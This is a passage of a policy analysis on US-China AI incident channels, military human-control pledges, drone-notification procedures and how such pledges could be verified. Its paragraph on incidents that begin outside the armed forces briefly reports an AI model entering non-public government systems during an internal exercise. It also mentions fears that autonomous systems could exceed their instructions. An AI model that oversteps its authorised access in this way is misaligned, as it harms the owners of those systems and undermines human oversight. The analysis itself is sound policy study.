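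Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack couldn't tell that this had happened. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the phrase for very different amounts of automation.

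Jiang's other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose state A's defensive software detects suspicious activity and automatically blocks some of state B's servers. B's software treats this as an attack and retaliates before anyone investigates. Over the hotline, A could say that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But an automated exchange could be over in seconds, so the call would mainly help to prevent another, and only if both sides could pause their software while they talked.

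Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is useful, because China has a record of not answering calls. Neither government had publicly endorsed the recommendations when Baptista and Chen wrote.

### Deciding when to report

A channel also needs a threshold for sending notices. If it is too low, duty officers will stop reading them, and if it is too high, they will arrive after the damage is done. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a test with eight criteria and applied it to ten incidents, most of them civilian. Under the test, five incidents called for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for no international response.

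One of the three cases involved military AI targeting. The test excluded it at the second step, regardless of its severity, because the researchers had followed existing laws that exempt military systems. A government that copied civilian reporting rules into a crisis channel could easily copy this exemption too.

Other parts of the test are more useful for militaries. Gomez and colleagues criticise EU and California rules that mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. They argue for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. A drone out of control near a rival's forces often meets these conditions. B knows that the link has failed, A can see where the drone is going, and they may have only minutes to act. The test also groups incidents with a common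 cause, so three minor failures of the same software could count as one serious incident.

In a hypothetical case, B flies 1,000 drone patrols a month near a disputed line. The control link drops on 100 of them. Ten of those drones lose contact for more than a minute, and one of the ten is heading for the line. If B reported every dropped link, A would receive 100 notices, 99 of which wouldn't matter to it. If B reported only harm, A might receive no notice until someone was hurt. If B reports drones that have been out of contact for a minute and are heading for the line, A receives the one notice it needs, a minute after the link drops.

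### A notification worked through

In another example, B loses contact at 14:02 with a patrol drone 12 kilometres from the line. The drone is flying toward the line at 3 kilometres a minute and will cross it at 14:06. B's duty officer waits the agreed minute, fills in a standard form and sends it at 14:04.

| B's message | What A can check | What A has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| We lost the control link at 14:02 | Whether the drone is still exchanging radio signals with B | That nobody is steering it |
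| It is one patrol drone of this type, with these markings and this transponder code | Its size, markings and code, if A's sensors are close enough | That B hasn't altered the drone |
| It is 6 km from the line, at this height, speed and heading | All of this, on radar | Nothing |
| It should turn back at 14:12 and has fuel for three hours | Whether it turns | How much fuel it has |
| It carries a camera and no weapons | Whether weapons hang outside | That there are no explosives inside |
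| None of our other aircraft will cross | Whether any large aircraft approach | That B has given the order |
| You may shoot it down, and we won't treat that as an attack | Only what B does afterwards | B's promise |
| We will send an update at 14:14 | Whether it arrives | Nothing |

The accurate position identifies the drone but doesn't show that it is harmless, since an attacker could give it too. The radio check is better evidence but not proof. If the drone is still sending video to B, A has reason to be suspicious, but a fault can break the link in only one direction. If the drone is silent, its link may be broken, or B may have programmed it to attack without one.

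If the drone turns at 14:12, 18 kilometres past the line, A can be fairly confident that it wasn't on a one-way attack. It could still have been spying, because a reconnaissance drone would also fly home. Permission to shoot the drone down is stronger evidence against both attack and spying, because A could then examine the wreckage.

The form leaves out why the link failed because, if A had been jamming the area, its engineers would learn from a detailed explanation which technique had worked. Shugart notes that a rival may deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts. Even the short form reveals some information, such as the ten-minute wait before turning back, but A could learn that by watching the drone.

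A's reply can be shorter. A acknowledges the message without accepting the explanation, and tells B that it will track the drone until 14:12 but will shoot it down if it approaches a particular base. B then knows in advance how to interpret a missile launch.

### "It was the AI"

A government that wanted to test a rival's defences could deliberately send a drone across the line and report a malfunction. Autonomy makes this claim harder to disprove, because the rival can't tell whether a person gave the order. Horowitz and Scharre point out that governments already had to wonder whether a rival's officers were following orders. But an officer can be questioned or put on trial, whereas few outsiders could examine a military's software.

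Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese contributors to Sisson's discussion, wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling real failures from hostile acts. Flight logs could provide some of this evidence. The drone could calculate a digital fingerprint of its log every few seconds and broadcast it. If B later released the log, A could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed it after the flight. A match wouldn't show that the log was accurate, because B controls the software that writes it. Releasing the log would also expose how the drone works, and Kahl warns that transparency can create security vulnerabilities and fears of espionage.

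It may be better to make blaming the software less useful as an excuse. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a 2015 US-China agreement against stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage, which failed partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An incident agreement could avoid the need to judge intent by making each state responsible for its craft whatever the cause. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is a precedent, since it makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Moscow paid 3 million Canadian dollars. Under a similar rule, B would have to pay for any damage its drone caused, even if it blamed the software.

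The excuse also becomes less believable the more often it is used. If B's drones normally stray across the line once every two years, five crossings in one year would happen by chance only about once in 5,800 years. A would then know that B was either lying or flying much less reliable drones than before, and in either case could demand that B keep them further away. A needs good records of routine incidents to make this comparison, which is a practical reason to report minor ones. The comparison doesn't help against a government that saves the excuse for one important occasion.

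An agreement that barred states from blaming an incident on AI error could make de-escalation harder. Leaders who want to avoid a fight sometimes need an explanation that lets both sides stop, even if they privately doubt it. An agreement could keep that option open by making states liable for such incidents without requiring them to admit intent.

### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could host the American side of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. These bodies would be less exposed to political quarrels and would have better access to people who understand the models.

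This makes sense for an incident like the theft of a powerful model, because companies and regulators would have the evidence and an army headquarters could do little about it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also recommends sending technical experts to AI talks, but alongside senior officials. Experts can explain a fault but can't commit their government to anything.

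However, a foreign ministry can't order an air defence crew to hold fire. In the worked example, a direct link between the two air operations centres delivers the message at 14:04, when the drone is 6 kilometres short of the line. By the civilian route, the message goes from B's operations centre to its defence ministry, then to its foreign ministry, A's foreign ministry, A's defence ministry and finally A's air defence centre. If each of these five steps takes two minutes, the message arrives at 14:14. By then the drone is 24 kilometres past the line if it hasn't turned back.

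It is also uncertain whether a civilian host would avoid the political delays. Karson and Koh expect the Cyberspace Administration to pass notices to technical staff without first going up the political chain, but Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington before the top leadership has settled on a response. She was writing about military crises, and the Cyberspace Administration has no comparable record to judge by.

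Washington has a different problem because several US agencies share responsibility for AI, while China's foreign ministry already handles it in its arms control department, according to Baptista and Chen. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies are able to set thresholds and authorise follow-up.

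The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Washington offers a compromise, since it has a civilian director and a military deputy. Karson and Koh mention it as a model, but would fill the deputy's post from the AI standards center, which would remove the link to the armed forces. For military incidents, the deputy should be an officer with a direct line to the operations centres. Another option is to divide the work by speed. Headquarters would directly exchange notices about moving craft and copy them to the civilian channel, which would handle slower incidents and the later review. The two governments could test either arrangement by sending practice notices at unannounced hours and measuring how long each takes to reach an air defence officer.

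## What governments have agreed on AI and crisis contact

Governments have agreed to much less than these proposals would require. No government is publicly known to have promised a rival that it will report a malfunction in its military AI. The closest thing is a US-China channel for AI incidents, which the two countries announced in September 2026 and have said little about since. Earlier texts deal with how a state manages its own military AI and with who decides to use nuclear weapons.

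### The 2023 Declaration and the REAIM conferences

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text that November and invited other states to endorse it. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The Declaration isn't legally binding. Endorsing states agree to review whether their military AI is lawful, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to test it. They also agree to train its users to limit automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

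These measures could indirectly help a crisis call. An officer with that training might listen more carefully to a rival's explanation, and a commander who can switch a system off can act on what the rival says. But the measures apply inside each state, and none requires a state to tell a rival about an accident. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran had not endorsed the Declaration, so in a crisis between the United States and any of these countries, or between India and Pakistan, at least one side has not committed to the measures.

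The February 2023 version included a clause under which states would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The November version left it out. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the final order to warning systems and briefings.

The Declaration first appeared at REAIM, a conference on responsible military AI that the Netherlands hosted with South Korea in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the next conference, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", which brought back the nuclear clause with the word "informing" and encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures. China attended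 but did not endorse it. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not.

The fall from about 60 to 35 may have happened partly because the American government changed in 2025 and some states followed its lead. It doesn't necessarily mean that governments have become less careful with military AI. But it leaves the general call to action of 2023 as the only current multilateral text on the subject that the two countries with the most advanced military AI have both endorsed.

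### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the American summary, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary included the same point. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

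The sentence is narrower than the clause the United States had accepted in 2022, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Software may still detect a launch, classify it, estimate its target and recommend a response. The American system would have complied fully during the false alarm that nearly reached Carter, even if he had ordered retaliation based on the false warning, because a human would have made the decision.

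Human control still helps crisis communication because a hotline is useful only if somebody at the other end can change the decision. If a machine could launch without an order, a leader who accepted the caller's explanation might be too late to stop the launch. The sentence on human control therefore helps keep a call useful, but it doesn't specify who would make one or how.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A White House official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Asia Society reports that neither the talks nor the envoy's post survived the change of administration in Washington, and blames this mainly on the lack of participants with technical expertise and authority over advanced models. Since then, no body has existed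 to develop the two governments' sentence on nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have withdrawn it, but it does not appear in the Chinese list of outcomes from the September 2026 summit.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The US government issued no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two sides were not equally prepared.

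The new talks involved different officials from those in Geneva. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues because many rounds of tariff talks had given them a fairly stable channel and they met often. The analysis also predicted that this would pull the agenda toward trade matters such as export controls. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first session would be shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

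On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US left its chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during these trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By that count, the 2024 Geneva talks belong to a separate process.

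Both governments then announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
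| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are so close that officials must have drafted them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, which is "super intelligence" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". The phrase is Trump's preferred term for AI, and if that is all it means, both versions of the channel cover the same incidents. But if an American official took it to mean only the most advanced models, the software that scores radar contacts on a warship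 would be covered by the Chinese version but not the American one.

The governments agreed to establish a channel, but neither text requires them to report anything. A government that kept silent about a serious incident would not be violating either text.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the American channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

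- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different commitments. "Any" decision would include a gun on a ship firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades because a crew may have only seconds. "Major" actions would probably exclude that gun. The third version covers only the launch of an operation, so software could choose targets once a person had started it. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have chosen each word carefully, but no published text shows which version the leaders accepted.

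Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's own appeal, and it mentions neither weapons nor military decisions. It also closely repeats what the Chinese side had published after the September summit. Beijing appears to have neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's wording since. Xi may have agreed to the military point in private, or Bessent may have interpreted a general remark as a military one.

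Trump's own description was vaguer. He told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the pledge would work nine days after the meeting.

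### Whether the dialogue and the channel exist yet

It is unclear whether the AI session promised for November took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have reported a session since. Officials may have met quietly, since the public learned of the September session only from a press briefing days later. They may also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised session. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent presented it as a chance to advance the dialogue and share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

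In November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found nothing in the public record about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what the receiving government should do when alerted. Berkowitz had noted in September that the kinds of notice each side would give were also unknown. No test message or exercise has been made public.

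Some of this may be ordinary delay. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened about seven months after the 1987 agreement to create them, and by that standard a US-China channel still unfinished in December would not be late. However, the 1987 agreement specified where the centers would be and which notices they would carry, while the 2026 texts leave both for later.

Staffing may be the slowest part on the American side. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, but the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI policy. Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. The government's main experts on testing models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April the White House removed the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop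 publishing its evaluations for a time. China has a similar gap, with at least eight bodies involved and no clear authority for judging the risks of an advanced model.

### Whether the channel would carry a military warning

In the invented encounter between A and B, the AI incident channel would probably go unused. A's software has mislabelled a drone as an attack, but A believes B is attacking, so it has no malfunction to report. B knows that the drone is harmless, but it can report only a broken radio link, which isn't an AI incident. B may suspect that A's software has made a mistake, but it can't see A's screen, and the channel Bessent described is for governments to report incidents with their own models.

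This difficulty applies to most false positives. A government can report a false alarm only after discovering the error, and by then it no longer needs the rival's help to find it. It may still need to explain what its forces did in the meantime. Suppose A's headquarters discovers that a language model has for two weeks been overstating B's preparations, and that A raised its alert level as a result. A could use the AI channel to say that it acted on a faulty analysis and is now standing down. But the armed forces would first have to tell the Treasury about a flaw in a classified system, and A would reveal how far its commanders rely on the model. A could avoid both problems by using a defence line to say only that it is lowering its alert level, which B can check.

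The channel is better suited to an incident that begins outside the armed forces. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American company's model did the same to a Chinese military network, Chinese officers could easily mistake it for a Pentagon attack. The company would know the truth first and American officials might learn it next, but US military headquarters might have nothing to tell Beijing when it called. A civilian channel linked to AI companies could provide an explanation that would not be available through defence lines.

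| Incident | Would the AI channel fit? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model breaks into a rival's network | Yes | The company has to tell its government quickly |
| Criminals steal an advanced model | Yes | Admitting the theft is embarrassing |
| A language model misleads a headquarters about a rival's plans | Possibly | Secrecy, and the error may go unnoticed |
| A ship's software labels a harmless drone as an attack | Probably not | The crew believes the label |
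| A drone loses its control link | No, unless AI caused it | The event is a radio fault |

The September texts do not connect the AI channel with the defence channels. The Chinese list puts the AI channel under its seventh item and mentions the separate military memorandum after the numbered items. The separation may be deliberate, because it lets one track continue if the other stalls. But in an incident with both a software fault and an approaching drone, the Treasury and the Pentagon might each assume that the other had called, and no message would be sent. Each government could avoid this by naming one duty officer who receives copies of everything sent on any of these channels.

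Treasury leadership has one advantage, which is that economic officials have kept talking during disputes that closed military channels. China kept several defence contacts closed from August 2022 to late 2023, but the US treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, met a Chinese vice premier in January 2023 and visited Beijing that July. These talks continued in part because both countries had money at stake. But trade also causes disputes, as the tariff war of 2025 showed, and the officials who would answer an AI alert are also negotiating over a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. The talks have survived one small test, when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips.

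### What human involvement rules out

Suppose both governments accept Bessent's description and carry it out in good faith. What the pledge forbids then depends on the version.

| Action | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" |
|---|---|---|
| Software starts a bombing campaign without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software fires one missile at an approaching drone | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
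| Software puts missile crews on higher alert | Forbidden | Unclear |
| An officer approves a recommended strike after four seconds | Allowed | Allowed |
| A minister orders an attack after reading a model's summary | Allowed | Allowed |

The word "major" refers to the size of an action, but a small action can be just as dangerous in a crisis. If A's ship automatically shot down B's drone, it could start a fight, though few people would call it a major operation. The version with "any" would cover this case, but navies could hardly follow it when a missile is seconds away. The peacetime pledge that Kahl suggests would be easier to follow than either version if it made an exception for incoming missiles.

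The larger gap is in the last two rows. Bessent's versions require a person to be involved, but none of them includes a minimum review time, a right to see the underlying data or an independent check. If software recommends 400 strikes in a day and 2% of them, or eight, are mistakes, an officer who rejects six of the mistakes complies with the pledge, and so does an officer who approves all 400 strikes.

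Past failures suggest that this gap matters more than full autonomy. Human officers gave the order to fire on Iran Air 655 and approved the strikes at Deir ez-Zor, and people decided how to respond to each of the nuclear false alarms. The case most likely to have breached a pledge of human involvement is that of the Patriot batteries of 2003, which the Defense Science Board considered too autonomous, but even their crews could intervene in at least some cases. Such a pledge would therefore have prevented few, if any, of these mistakes.

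Signing Bessent's sentence would also require little change from either military. Since 2012, American policy has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the PLA's newspaper regularly affirms that commanders decide.

### Why neither side can check

A missile launched by software looks the same on radar as one launched with an officer's approval. The difference is a setting in the command system that a technician can change in seconds. Inspectors under New START could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile, and missiles were difficult to hide. But an inspector who saw an approval button in a command system would not know whether a later software update had removed it. Few militaries would let a rival inspect the system closely anyway, because that would also reveal how it chooses targets.

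Reaction times are weak evidence of whether a person is deciding each shot. If A's batteries always respond within two seconds, B may conclude that no person is, but A could hide this by adding a 30-second delay to the program. B could also be wrong to conclude that no person was involved, since an officer might have approved the response in advance.

To prove its good faith, a state could have officers sign each approval with a personal cryptographic key, and later show a rival the record for one incident. The record would prove that somebody's key had approved the strike at 14:02, but not that an officer had read anything first, or even that a person had used the key. Spies, defectors and purchasing documents can reveal more about how a force works in practice, but governments rarely get such information during a crisis and may not trust it when they do.

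The temptation to break the pledge is also greatest in war, when compliance is hardest to check. A commander loses little by waiting for approval in peacetime, but under heavy wartime jamming a drone that needs approval may be useless. Each side will then expect the other to have let its drones act without approval.

### What an unverified pledge is worth

Supporters value the channel as a confidence-building measure. Lonergan notes that China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP in September, in a report carried by ABC News, that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make the improvement in relations last. Bessent argued that the pledge on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, so the rivalry over AI need not undermine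 it.

The sceptics mostly doubt that the channel can work as described. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust may hold it back. These objections are about missing details, which officials could supply in a few months if their leaders wanted them to.

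A deeper problem with the pledge on human involvement is that, like a denial in a crisis, it should hardly change a rival's estimate, because a government that planned to let software decide would make the same promise. The pledge may have more effect at home. An officer who objects to a fully automatic setting can point to something the president said, and a ministry can write the requirement into its contracts and training. This works better where officers can safely object and the promise is in writing. At present, an American officer would have to cite a television interview, and a Chinese officer would have only Xi's general remark about human control.
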